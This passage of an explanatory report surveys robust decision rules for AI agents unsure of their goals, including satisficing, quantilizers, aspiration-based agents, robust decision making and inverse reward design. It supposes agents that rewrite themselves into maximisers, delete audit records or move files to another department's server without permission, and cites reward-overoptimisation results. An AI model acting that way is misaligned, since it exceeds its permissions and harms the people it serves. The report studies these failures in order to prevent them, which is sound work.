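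But a majority of parties can then outvote the rest. B passes a threshold of 50 under H1 and H2 but destroys the audit records, which the legal department would be unlikely to accept. Requiring a policy to pass under every goal avoids this. It also helps if the company wants a blend of the goals, because a policy that meets every threshold, unlike one that meets only two of three, is guaranteed to meet any weighted average of them. For example, D is worth 50 under H1 and 30 under H3, so it is worth 40 to a company that cares about both equally.

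When a request is short and specific, the user probably wanted something definite enough that the hypotheses can be treated as rival answers about what it was. The second picture often seems more accurate for a broad instruction to serve an organisation's interests.

### Approval voting and the choice of threshold

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust policy should only have to be good enough, when an agent could instead choose the policy that is best under the most possibilities. They trace this alternative to Martin Starr, whose original domain criterion counted the probability assignments under which a policy was best. McPhail and colleagues use the same name for the version that counts the possibilities under which a policy is good enough.

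They compare the two rules to voting systems. Counting first places is like an ordinary election, in which each voter names one candidate. Counting passes is like approval voting, in which each voter may approve of several candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins an ordinary election. But if the ballot offers two versions of it, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax alone then wins by 40% to 30% and 30%. With approval voting, most of these supporters would approve of both versions, so the split would do no harm.

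This matters for an agent because the list of policies is partly arbitrary. Anyone can turn "archive the old files" into two policies by naming two places to put them. Under approval voting, adding a losing option never changes which of the others wins, as long as each voter's standard of approval stays the same.

If "good enough" means "close to the best available", as RDM researchers usually define it, the standard can change when the agent discovers a new policy. Suppose the disk-space agent accepts any policy within 25 points of the best one under each hypothesis. C passes under all three and wins. Then the agent discovers F, the protected store for audit records, which is worth 90 under H3. C is now 75 points short of the best under H3, so it passes under only two hypotheses, as B does. F passes under one and loses. If the agent breaks the tie between B and C by their averages, discovering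 a better way to protect the audit records leads it to choose B, which deletes them.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that an outcome can be a catastrophe without being much worse than the best one available. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. The RAND researchers used regret because planners want a choice that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think that avoiding the effect of losing options matters much more.

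A fixed threshold gives no guidance when no policy can meet it. In the original disk-space table, no policy exceeds 40 under H3, so if the company requires 50 there, every policy fails. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each policy with the best one available under the same hypothesis. With a fixed threshold, an agent could report that no policy passes and ask the company to reconsider, which is safer than lowering the threshold without telling the company.

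The comparison with elections also gives only limited support to robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that approval voting may be better than naming one favourite but still worse than some voting method that uses no threshold. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying a rule that combines robustness with satisficing.

### Comparing goals without a common unit

With a separate threshold for each goal, the counting rule avoids the problem of units that affects averaging, maximin and minimax regret, as the disk-space case showed. The agent needs only a list of acceptable policies for each goal, not numbers. The legal department could decide that only D and E of the five policies are acceptable, and the storage team could make its own list without knowing how the lawyers made theirs.

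The agent still needs the thresholds, and it needs weights if no policy meets the threshold under every goal. Suppose the company asks for at least 60 under H1, 60 under H2 and 30 under H3. B and C meet the first two thresholds but not the third, D meets only the third, and no policy meets all three. Someone must relax a requirement or decide which goal matters most, and either decision requires comparing the goals. The company can avoid that comparison if some policy meets every threshold.

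Long and colleagues' version for several objectives gives each objective its own target and weight, then minimises the weighted sum of the fragilities. If all the H3 values and the H3 target triple, the fragility under H3 triples too, so its weight must fall to a third to leave the decision unchanged. The weights therefore convert the fragilities to a common unit. The rule needs this conversion because it takes account of how badly a policy fails, which a pass-or-fail count ignores.

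Designers can try to infer thresholds from people's behaviour. *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* describes a method that trains an agent to exceed the standards implicit in people's demonstrations. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may still regard the landing as acceptable because the spacecraft did not crash. If an agent is much more capable than its demonstrators, one policy may satisfy people who care about different things. The method helps only if the demonstrations reveal the relevant standards. If the demonstrators never encountered audit records, for example, designers cannot infer from their behaviour how many the agent may delete.

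A threshold that is too low causes different problems from one that is too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, a 2026 paper on learning by trial and error, examines a rule that multiplies each action's share of past trials by its average surplus or shortfall against the threshold, then picks the action with the highest result. Suppose one action earns 40 on average and another earns 50. With a threshold of 45, the agent settles on the better action. With a threshold of 35, it may settle on either, depending on which it tried more often at the start. With a threshold of 60, it never settles, and tries the worse action about a third of the time. For an agent that deletes files, such endless experimenting could do more damage than settling for a modest result. The paper also examines ways to adjust an unattainable threshold from experience.

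### The dispute over info-gap

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has criticised info-gap theory for years. One of his objections is that it presents itself as an alternative to maximin but is really an example of it. The mathematics supports him. Let an agent choose both a policy x and a size of error a, and define a payoff:

payoff = a if x meets the threshold at the true value u, and 0 if it does not

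The agent now picks the x and a with the highest worst-case payoff over every u within the error a. For C at a threshold of 45, an error of 0.2 guarantees a payoff of 0.2, because C still meets the threshold. An error of 0.4 guarantees nothing, because C could miss it. The best guaranteed payoff is one third, which equals C's info-gap robustness.

Ben-Haim replies that ordinary maximin requires knowing the largest possible error and can choose a different policy from robust satisficing, as the disk-space case showed. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso add that maximin is a way to manage bad outcomes, while robust satisficing is a way to manage uncertainty. Info-gap is a maximin problem, as critics say, but its payoff is the size of the error a policy can tolerate, not the value of the result, so it doesn't guarantee the best worst case that people usually want from maximin.

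In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, Sniedovich argues that what matters is which quantity someone optimises and which they only satisfice. He accuses info-gap's supporters of overlooking robust optimisation when they claim that optimal solutions are not robust. Anyone who values robustness can include it in the objective and then optimise. Schwartz and colleagues had already answered a similar suggestion, arguing that the enlarged objective would also rest on uncertain estimates, so one should still ask how wrong those could be. That is reasonable advice, but it applies to any method, including info-gap with its own model of error.

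Sniedovich's other main objection is more damaging. Under deep uncertainty the best estimate may be poor, yet info-gap searches outward from it and stops at the first failure. Suppose the agent estimates that 20 of 100 old folders contain audit records. One plan is good enough if the true number is between 10 and 30, and another if it is between 15 and 100. The first can withstand an error of 10 and the second an error of only 5, so info-gap ranks the first higher. But the second plan is good enough over a far larger part of the range, so it seems more robust if the estimate is little better than a guess.

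Info-gap's defenders say that the method does not assume the estimate is accurate. Schwartz and colleagues use the example of an estimate that the sea will rise by one centimetre per decade. Planners may have no idea how wrong this is, but they can still ask how wrong it could be before a policy fails. Schwartz and colleagues accept that the planners must be willing to judge what they know and what they don't. This is a reason to ask that question, but it doesn't show that the answer should decide the choice, because a robustness of 10 folders is reassuring only to someone with a reason to think that larger errors are unlikely.

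For a trained AI, the estimate may be least accurate where the agent relies on it most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that is small for every policy from one that is small only on tested cases. If the estimated value of every policy is within ε of its real value, the policy with the best estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best policy. But an error that is small on tested cases can be much larger for the policies that optimisation finds. An info-gap calculation based on the tested cases would then make those policies look more robust than they are.

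Long and colleagues' rule partly answers Sniedovich's objection because it limits the shortfall for every possible distribution, not only for those near the estimate. But it allows larger shortfalls for distributions further from the estimate, so the worse the estimate, the weaker the agent's protection.

### What a threshold fails to rule out

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an essay of October 2011, Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer, an AI with a limited target, may be as dangerous as a maximiser, which always wants more. Many people have hoped that a satisficer would be safer. A satisficer whose target is an average of at least nine paperclips might reach it by making ten with 90% certainty. If it can modify itself, it can also reach the target by becoming an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible. A maximiser always does at least as well on average as a satisficer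 in the same position, so this plan meets the target whenever the satisficer's own plan does. It may also be simpler to carry out. Armstrong's conclusion applies unless the satisficer's designers exclude such plans.

The essay shows that the agent may become a maximiser, but not that it would choose to. A reader supplied a case where it must. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her average would be 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten, and her average would be 9. Sally must therefore become a maximiser before the toss to meet her target. An agent that could commit to a whole plan would not need to rewrite itself, but it would behave as the maximiser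 does.

A threshold on the average also allows extreme gambles. A one-in-a-billion chance of making ten billion paperclips is worth ten on average, so it passes. Designers could prevent this by giving no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. Armstrong notes that the result is a maximiser with a capped score, which might keep recounting its nine paperclips to become slightly more certain that they exist.

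Using several goals rules out some harmful plans, but not all of them. If the only requirement is 50 points for freeing space, the disk-space agent may wipe the whole disk. Requirements about live projects and audit records rule that out. But suppose the agent moves every old file to another department's server without permission. This frees the space, breaks no project and keeps every record, so the plan passes under H1, H2 and H3, none of which includes the other department.

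In the discussion of his essay, Armstrong pointed out that several thresholds reduce to one if an agent subtracts each threshold from the corresponding value and requires the smallest difference to be positive. Another commenter replied that people care about hundreds of things, many of them connected, so a plan that satisfies most of them will probably not neglect the rest entirely. That seems plausible for closely related goals, but it offers little protection against a plan that nobody has considered. A threshold also gives an agent no reason to prefer an ordinary plan to a strange one.

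### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does favour ordinary plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's rule starts from a base distribution, which gives a probability to each action in a set, such as the actions human traders might take. An agent that follows the rule, called a q-quantilizer, ranks these actions by their estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top tenth if q is 0.1.

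The safety guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. A 0.1-quantilizer makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If every action has some hidden harm that is never negative, then:

average harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm from the base distribution

The same arithmetic applies to Armstrong's problem. If the base distribution includes a one-in-a-million chance of building a maximiser, a 0.1-quantilizer builds one with a probability of at most one in 100,000. It would also rarely move files to another department's server if human administrators rarely do so.

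An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why picking from the top fraction can beat picking the top action. A model can produce three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third output comes first. A quantilizer that used these numbers would do as follows:

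| Choice | Chance of the third output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | 2% | 0.74 |
| Pick from the top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| Pick from the top tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| Always pick the top output | 100% | 0.40 |

The top-half quantilizer does best because it mostly removes the mediocre second output while adding little of the third. Finding the best fraction requires knowing the true values, but both quantilizers here do better than copying and much better than maximising.

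According to *When to use quantilization*, the guarantee gives the best available lower bound if the reward leaves out only harms and those harms are limited on average in the base distribution. The idea is that teachers may forget to list some failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. If they do leave out such mistakes, the guarantee offers little.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives numerical examples of both situations for a related method, which draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The base distribution has a true reward of 0.31. When the score overrates a rare output, moderate selection raises the true reward to about 0.68, but stronger selection lowers it towards 0.10. When the score overrates an output that is already easy to reach, selection makes the result worse from the start. Staying close to normal behaviour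 does not protect against this second kind of error. Another method in the paper had a fixed limit on how much it could change the model's behaviour, yet its true reward fell to 0.04 while its score rose to 0.87.

The guarantee is also weaker for long tasks. An agent that makes ten decisions, picking from the top tenth of options each time, can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans brings the limit back to ten times, but it requires a base distribution over whole plans, which may not exist for tasks that no human has done.

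Cross and colleagues use a continuous version of their model to show why the strength of optimisation matters. They construct a catastrophic value function that differs from the correct one only in a tiny region around the worst outcome. A weak optimiser would seldom reach that region, but a strong one would concentrate almost entirely on it. They concede that such a function is not particularly natural.

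Developers already restrain optimisation in a loosely similar way. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), they train general-purpose models in several stages and keep each stage close to the one before. But the stages have different and partly conflicting objectives, which the paper describes as a further obstacle to safety guarantees. The base distribution is then itself the product of imperfect goals.

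Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because it would weaken all of an agent's planning, not only the harmful part, and so significantly reduce performance. The plan presents training agents on a human overseer's approval of each step as more promising, because they would not learn to pursue long, unapproved plans. The objection to limiting optimisation is strong for a product in daily use, but weaker for a rare decision that nobody can undo, where a company may willingly accept worse average performance.

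### Aspiration-based agents

Quantilizers still favour higher scores, whereas SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents that have no objective to maximise. The designers specify an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable results, and the agent looks for a policy whose average result falls within that range. Unlike an ordinary threshold, an aspiration can have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

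*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) shows how this works when a task has many steps. With a single measure of success, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average results it could reach from its present state and after each available action. For each action, it then shifts the aspiration, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what is possible after that action. It repeats this at the next state with the adjusted aspiration. With several measures, the intervals become regions in a space with one dimension per measure. In the single-measure case, a change in how the agent passes its aspiration on to later states turns the method into a form of quantilizing.

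Suppose the disk-space agent has aspirations of 60 under H1, 56 under H2 and 24 under H3. It can meet all three exactly by choosing C with probability 40% and D with probability 60%. If the designers had specified only the aspiration under H1, the agent could also have met it by choosing A, which deletes every old file, with probability 5/9 and E otherwise. A policy can therefore meet an aspiration on average while sometimes taking extreme actions. Heitzig's group is also studying separate safety criteria for choosing among the policies that fulfil an aspiration, and the method probably needs these criteria if it is to be safer than an ordinary satisficer.

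*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) gives explicit rules for that choice, based on the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspirations. For each goal, the agent keeps a target and a floor that the target may not fall below. If some option meets all the targets and there is room for improvement, the agent raises the target for the most urgent goal. If there is no room, it leaves the targets unchanged and breaks ties by a fixed order of priority, or chooses a conservative standby option when its uncertainty is high. For the disk-space agent, standing by might mean deleting nothing until someone answers a question. The designers still have to supply the floors and the order of priority.

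Learning such behaviour from experience has proved harder than planning it. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) adapts a standard reinforcement learning method so that the agent aims for a stated average reward instead of the highest one. Preliminary results were promising when the agent chose repeatedly among a few actions with random rewards. In more complex environments, the algorithm worked less well and had trouble converging on a stable policy.

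## Planning studies: where plans fail, and how robustness rules compare

The rules described so far are for choosing from an existing list of policies. In robust decision making (RDM), which dates from around 2000, planners also try to improve the list by finding where each plan fails and revising it. Planners have applied RDM and rival methods to climate policy, water supply and coastal defences. They are mostly uncertain about how the world will turn out, but the same methods can be used to find the goals under which a policy fails.

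RDM grew out of scenario planning, in which an organisation prepares for a few imagined futures. A 1996 guide that Mogensen and Thorstad mention recommended using only two or three to keep the exercise manageable, but a computer can test a plan against thousands.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions by subsidising clean technology as well as taxing carbon. Standard economic theory favours the tax alone unless markets fail in some way. A subsidy can pay for itself if early buyers help later ones by bringing down the price or showing how well the technology works. Nobody knew how large these effects would be.

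The analysis starts with a simulation of the world economy in which businesses differ in what they want from an energy technology and how much risk they will accept. Each business picks a technology with high, medium or low emissions, based on the price it expects to pay and the experience of other users. Together these choices determine energy costs and emissions, which both affect economic growth.

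The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them poorly known. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of values that fitted the evidence. The simulated economy had to reproduce the market shares and emissions of 1995, and no new technology could grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. A computer search found 1,611 such combinations. In these plausible futures, yearly emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 billion tonnes to more than 30 billion. An agent that is unsure of its goal could similarly filter reward hypotheses, keeping those under which its designers' past decisions make sense. This would shorten the list without giving any hypothesis a probability.

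Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, and a combination of the two. The tax starts at $100 per ton and rises by 5% a year, and the subsidy pays 40% of the technology's cost. All three strategies respond to events. For example, the tax returns to its starting level if the world economy shrinks, and the subsidy ends once the technology has half the market, or if it still has less than a fifth after 15 years.

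Testing every strategy in every plausible future would have taken too long, and the results would have been hard to interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore used a statistical analysis to find the four parameters that most affected the market share of clean technology: how fast the technology's price falls with use, how many other users each business consults, how averse businesses are to risk, and how much businesses differ from one another. Robalino and Lempert added the severity of climate damage as a fifth parameter, varied all five over a grid, and held the rest at their average values. A strategy's regret at each point on the grid was how far its economic output from 1995 to 2045 fell short of the best strategy's output at that point, with later output discounted.

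The tax alone did best when businesses were similar, learned little from one another and prices fell little. When these effects were more than negligible, the combined strategy did better and made economic output less variable. Subsidies alone were never viable. Robalino and Lempert then worked out which probabilities would justify each choice, instead of assuming them at the start. A government need only put the odds that the benefits of early adoption are important at about one to two to prefer the combined strategy.

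The grid covered only a small part of the full range of futures, so conclusions drawn from it might fail elsewhere. As a last step, Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 further points across the whole range for counterexamples. They found a few more cases in which the tax alone did better, such as when businesses learned nothing from one another or when energy costs had no effect on growth. At some other points, random variation was too large to tell the strategies apart. If an analyst finds serious failures this way, they can add a new strategy and repeat the process.

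The finding still depends on the model. In an earlier version, climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the carbon dioxide that had built up in the atmosphere, and the results were less favourable to the combined strategy. Robalino and Lempert also call their account of how businesses learn from one another "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks. Their study also compared only three strategies. A newer study of the United States, described in Scimex's *'Carrots' can't save the climate*, tested policies that begin with subsidies and add a carbon price only in 2035 or 2045. The eventual price had to be at least as high as it would have been without subsidies. The older study could not have shown this problem because none of its strategies delayed the tax.

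### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

Scenario discovery makes thousands of simulated failures useful by searching statistically for simple conditions that describe most of them. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied the idea to water management in California. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed it further in 2010, using a proposal that the United States should get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025.

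*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) describes a study of when this policy would be unacceptably expensive. The dataset contains 882 simulation runs, each with a different combination of values for nine uncertain factors, including the cost of producing biofuel and how strongly demand for transport responds to prices. The policy was too expensive in 89 of the runs, about one in ten.

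The usual search algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with a box that contains every run. For each factor, it considers cutting a thin slice off the top or the bottom of the range, such as the tenth of the runs with the highest biofuel costs. It makes the cut that leaves the largest share of failures in the box, then looks for the next one. The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a little of the data. The result is a series of smaller and smaller boxes, from which the analyst chooses by three criteria:

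- Coverage is the share of all the failures that lie inside the box.
- Density is the share of the runs inside the box that are failures.
- Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box, which analysts usually judge by the number of factors it restricts.

A smaller box usually has a higher density but lower coverage. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial that repeats the search on Bryant and Lempert's data, shows how an analyst can handle this trade-off. The algorithm's final box contains only failures, but it needs six conditions and covers just 51% of all the failures. The tutorial goes back to an earlier box with four conditions and drops one that is not statistically significant. The remaining conditions are a supply of cheap biomass below about 756 million tons, a fallback source of biomass that costs more than $150 a ton, and demand for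 transport that falls by less than 0.42% when prices rise by 1%.

This box contains 95 runs, of which 68 are failures, giving it a density of 72% and a coverage of 76%. A planner who knows these conditions can watch for them and knows which part of the policy to change. But a second search among the other 21 failures found no adequate box, so about a quarter of the expensive futures remain without a simple explanation.

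The basic version of PRIM also has trouble with factors that are categories, such as a choice between six possible patterns of economic growth. Removing one category can discard a large part of the data in a single cut, and basic PRIM makes such cuts too readily. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested versions that account for how many runs each cut removes. On 20,000 runs of a model of the European energy system, these versions found boxes with better coverage and density.

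Boxes also describe slanted boundaries badly, because their sides are parallel to the axes. Rotating the data before searching can help, but the resulting rules combine several factors and are harder to explain. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) built a set of artificial shapes for testing such algorithms. They found that an algorithm that can cut at an angle did no better than PRIM or an older method based on decision trees.

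### Searching over possible goals

Designers can use the same procedure on goals by varying the weights that they might put on different harms. Suppose an agent's policy for clearing a server disrupts some projects and loses some records. Its value is:

value = 90 − 30x − 80y

Here x is the weight the designers might put on the disrupted projects, and y is the weight they might put on the lost records. Both weights lie between 0 and 1. The policy fails if its value is below 40. To test it, the designers divide the range of possible weights into a 10 by 10 grid and calculate the policy's value at the midpoint of each cell. The policy fails at 56 of the 100 midpoints.

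PRIM can now remove one row or column of the grid at a time. At each step shown here, removing the lowest remaining values of y raises the density most:

| Box | Points | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 100 | 56 | 56% | 100% |
| y above 0.3 | 70 | 56 | 80% | 100% |
| y above 0.4 | 60 | 53 | 88% | 95% |
| y above 0.5 | 50 | 48 | 96% | 86% |
| y above 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 71% |

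The box with y above 0.5 is a reasonable choice because it describes most of the failures with one condition. It leaves out eight failures, where y is between 0.3 and 0.5 and x is fairly high, because the true boundary is the slanted line 30x + 80y = 50. A second box, with x above 0.7 and y between 0.3 and 0.5, would contain six of the eight and no successes.

Deciding whether y is above or below 0.5 would help the designers much more than deciding the same about x. The policy fails at 8 of the 50 points where y is below 0.5 and at 48 of the 50 where it is above. For x, the corresponding counts are 23 and 33. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask how much the records matter.

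The designers could also change the policy. Suppose the agent backs up some records first, which lowers the value by 10 but halves the harm from lost records. The value is then 80 − 30x − 40y, and the policy fails at 37 points instead of 56. It still passes everywhere the original did. Its failures cluster where both weights are above 0.5. The policy fails at 24 of the 25 points in that box, but these are only 65% of its failures. The designers may want to settle the weight on disrupted projects next, since after this revision it matters nearly as much as the weight on lost records.

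A density of 96% means that the policy fails at 96% of the grid points where y is above 0.5, not that it has a 96% chance of failing there. If the designers had considered only values of y below 0.5, the original policy would have failed at 16% of the points instead of 56%. The range chosen for the grid therefore influences the result much as a set of probabilities would, and the counting rule has the same problem. The formula also converts both harms into a common unit before the search begins. PRIM can cut only along factors that somebody has included, so it cannot reveal that the designers also care about a third harm.

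### When measures of robustness disagree

Finding a plan's weaknesses does not settle which plan to choose. Suppose the designers add a cautious policy that frees less space and is worth 50 − 10x − 10y. The table compares the three policies over the same 100 points, with the best score in bold.

| Measure | Original | Revised | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 35 | **45** | 40 |
| Lowest value | −14.5 | 13.5 | **31** |
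| Largest regret | 45.5 | **17.5** | 35.5 |
| Largest regret, as a share of the best value | 147% | 56% | **42%** |
| Points with a value of at least 40 | 44 | **63** | 55 |
| Points with a value of at least 30 | 56 | 83 | **100** |

All six measures rank the original policy last, even though it is the best of the three when lost records hardly matter. Three measures rank one of the other two policies first, and three rank the other first. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 changes which policy ranks first, and so does expressing regret as a percentage.

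The two regret measures disagree because the revised policy's largest shortfall comes where both harms matter a great deal and no policy is worth much. It falls 17.5 points short there, more than half of the 31 points available. The cautious policy falls 35.5 points short where neither harm matters much, but that is less than half of the 84.5 points available in that case. RDM researchers use both kinds of regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad found no details about how small regret has to be for a plan to count as robust.

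RDM researchers also use more than one definition of robustness. *Robust Satisficing Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Complex Missions* takes two from the RDM literature and derives a different flight policy from each. Under one definition, a robust policy gives up some of its best performance to become less sensitive to uncertainty. Under the other, it does well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures. Like minimax regret, the second definition depends on which alternatives are available.

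In a 2015 study of water systems, Jonathan Herman and colleagues found that different measures of robustness can rank the same plans differently. The three steps that McPhail and colleagues identified help explain why. For instance, the two threshold measures in the table differ only in the first step, where they use different cutoffs between passing and failing. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a plan is "robust" unless they know which measure and threshold the planner used.

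### RDM and info-gap compared

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared RDM with info-gap theory on a single problem. Robert Lempert had helped develop RDM and Jim Hall had published work in favour of info-gap, so the team had an experienced user of each method. The problem was to choose a path for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might change abruptly past an unknown threshold and governments might learn about that threshold over time.

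Moshe Sniedovich, a critic of info-gap, reviewed a draft of the study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). According to his review, the draft considered four strategies and 2,662 combinations of values for the uncertain parameters, using results from a modified version of DICE, a model of the climate and the economy.

Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. The methods differ in the order of their analyses and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

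The two procedures are very different, but they agree on which of the three policies for clearing the server to favour. Suppose the designers' best estimate is 0.2 for both weights, and both could be wrong by the same amount. With a threshold of 40, the original policy meets it until the error reaches about 0.25, the cautious policy until 0.30, and the revised policy until 0.37. Info-gap therefore favours the revised policy, as does a count of grid points. Both methods favour the cautious policy if the threshold is 30, so the threshold matters more here than the choice between the two methods.

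Sniedovich repeated the objection that info-gap searches only near the best estimate. This is a fair criticism of the info-gap half of the study. Four strategies and 2,662 combinations give only 10,648 results, so the researchers could have checked them all without depending on the estimate. The similar recommendations suggest that the narrower search did little harm in this case, but a single climate problem cannot show how often that would be true.

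Sniedovich also noticed that the draft described both methods as summarising trade-offs without strictly ranking the options, whereas Ben-Haim and other info-gap researchers had repeatedly written that the most robust option should be chosen. The disagreement matters for AI because an agent working alone must choose one action, while a government can debate a summary of trade-offs.

Evgenii Matrosov and colleagues also compared RDM with info-gap in 2013, this time for water supply. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (2012), McInerney, Lempert and Keller compared decision rules instead of whole methods. They used a model of the climate and economy to compare ordinary averaging with two rules that give more weight to the worst cases.

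*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* compares RDM with a full probabilistic analysis, in which analysts must state all their judgements at the start and the recommendation follows from the probabilities and decision rule they choose. In the case studied, the recommendation was not to upgrade coastal infrastructure early, because doing so had a higher expected cost than waiting. The paper argues that decision-makers also need to find the information credible and see how the analysts reached their result, and that the recommendation is not the main product of the analysis. RDM helps meet these needs because it can show people which assumptions would make a plan fail before they have agreed on how likely those assumptions are.

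### Recommendations and outcomes

These studies compare what different methods recommend. They seldom show which recommendation led to better results, because the effects of a climate policy or a reservoir take decades to appear. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that RDM is too recent for anyone to have observed its long-run results. Lempert and colleagues themselves wrote in 2006 that the claim that RDM improves decisions would have to be tested empirically.

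Supporters of RDM can point to the poor record of traditional methods in deeply uncertain situations. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this evidence does not favour RDM over other alternatives, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also doubt the indirect argument that RDM is the sort of method that should work, given what psychologists know about human judgement. If people had good evidence about which decision methods succeed over very long periods, they would be much less uncertain.

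Some researchers have tested how people use these tools. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, ran two experiments on the results of scenario discovery and interviewed decision-makers. The participants preferred more accurate descriptions of when a policy fails. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared the effects of scenarios and forecasts by asking people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives. They noted that little earlier research had tested those effects. Such experiments can show whether a tool changes people's choices or makes a problem easier to understand, but a preference for one kind of scenario is only weak evidence that the resulting policy will be better.

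Experience from real planning is also limited, because few organisations carry these methods through to a decision. *Lost in Projection*, a 2026 study of climate risk assessments, found that only two of the assessments (8.3%) showed how to account for deep uncertainty in adaptation planning. One was Gibraltar's, which based future action on the territory's vulnerability instead of on the expected effects of a single emissions scenario.

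The planning evidence is also limited when the uncertainty is about goals. Robalino and Lempert judged all three of their strategies by economic output, so they could subtract one result from another in every future. An agent choosing among reward hypotheses has no such fixed measure, because it is unsure how to measure value. It can search for failures in much the same way, as in the server example, but only after somebody has put the possible goals on a common scale or set a separate threshold for each.

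An AI agent's mistakes are in one respect easier to study than mistakes in climate planning. Nobody can rerun the coming century under a different carbon tax, but an experimenter can test several decision rules on the same simulated task thousands of times and compare their results as well as their recommendations.

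## Small simulated tasks with an uncertain reward

The simulated experiments that introduced the main methods for acting on an uncertain reward date from 2009 to 2023. The earliest used small random tasks and grids, and later ones extended the methods to simulated robots and a video game.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested in Lavaland, starts from a reward function that a designer has written for a training environment. The robot does not adopt this function as its goal. It works out which goals would have made the designer likely to write it, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training:

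P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average value, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β measures the designer's reliability. The designer writes rewards at random when β is 0, and almost always writes one with the highest V when β is large. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over intended rewards.

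Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across 10 squares of dirt and one across 6 squares of grass, and the written reward sends the robot across the dirt. Each square of dirt loses 1 point, and the robot initially considers it equally likely that each square of grass loses 1 point or 3. If grass loses 1 point, the dirt route scores −10 and the grass route −6, so a good designer would have sent the robot across the grass. If grass loses 3 points, the grass route scores −18. Assume the designer could have written only two rewards, one for each route. With β at 0.5, the designer would pick the dirt 12% of the time if grass loses 1 point and 98% of the time if it loses 3. The probability that grass loses 3 points therefore rises from 50% to 89%. With β at 0.1, it rises only to 63%, because a less reliable designer's choice is weaker evidence.

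The training maps contain no lava, so V is the same whatever lava is worth, and each hypothesis about lava's value keeps its prior probability. This holds even if the written reward assigns lava a number, because that number never affected the behaviour the designer was checking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the method to the way people understand "some of the apples are red". The sentence is literally true even if all the apples are red, but listeners assume that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

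Getting actual probabilities takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to compare the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written and solve a planning problem for each. The researchers tried two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other treats the written reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and applies a standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations.

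### What happened in Lavaland

Lavaland is a grid on which a robot moves one square at a time. The intended goal is to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often two robots entered lava. One took the written reward literally, and the other sampled rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them.

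The experiment had four versions:

- The robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave lava an arbitrary value.
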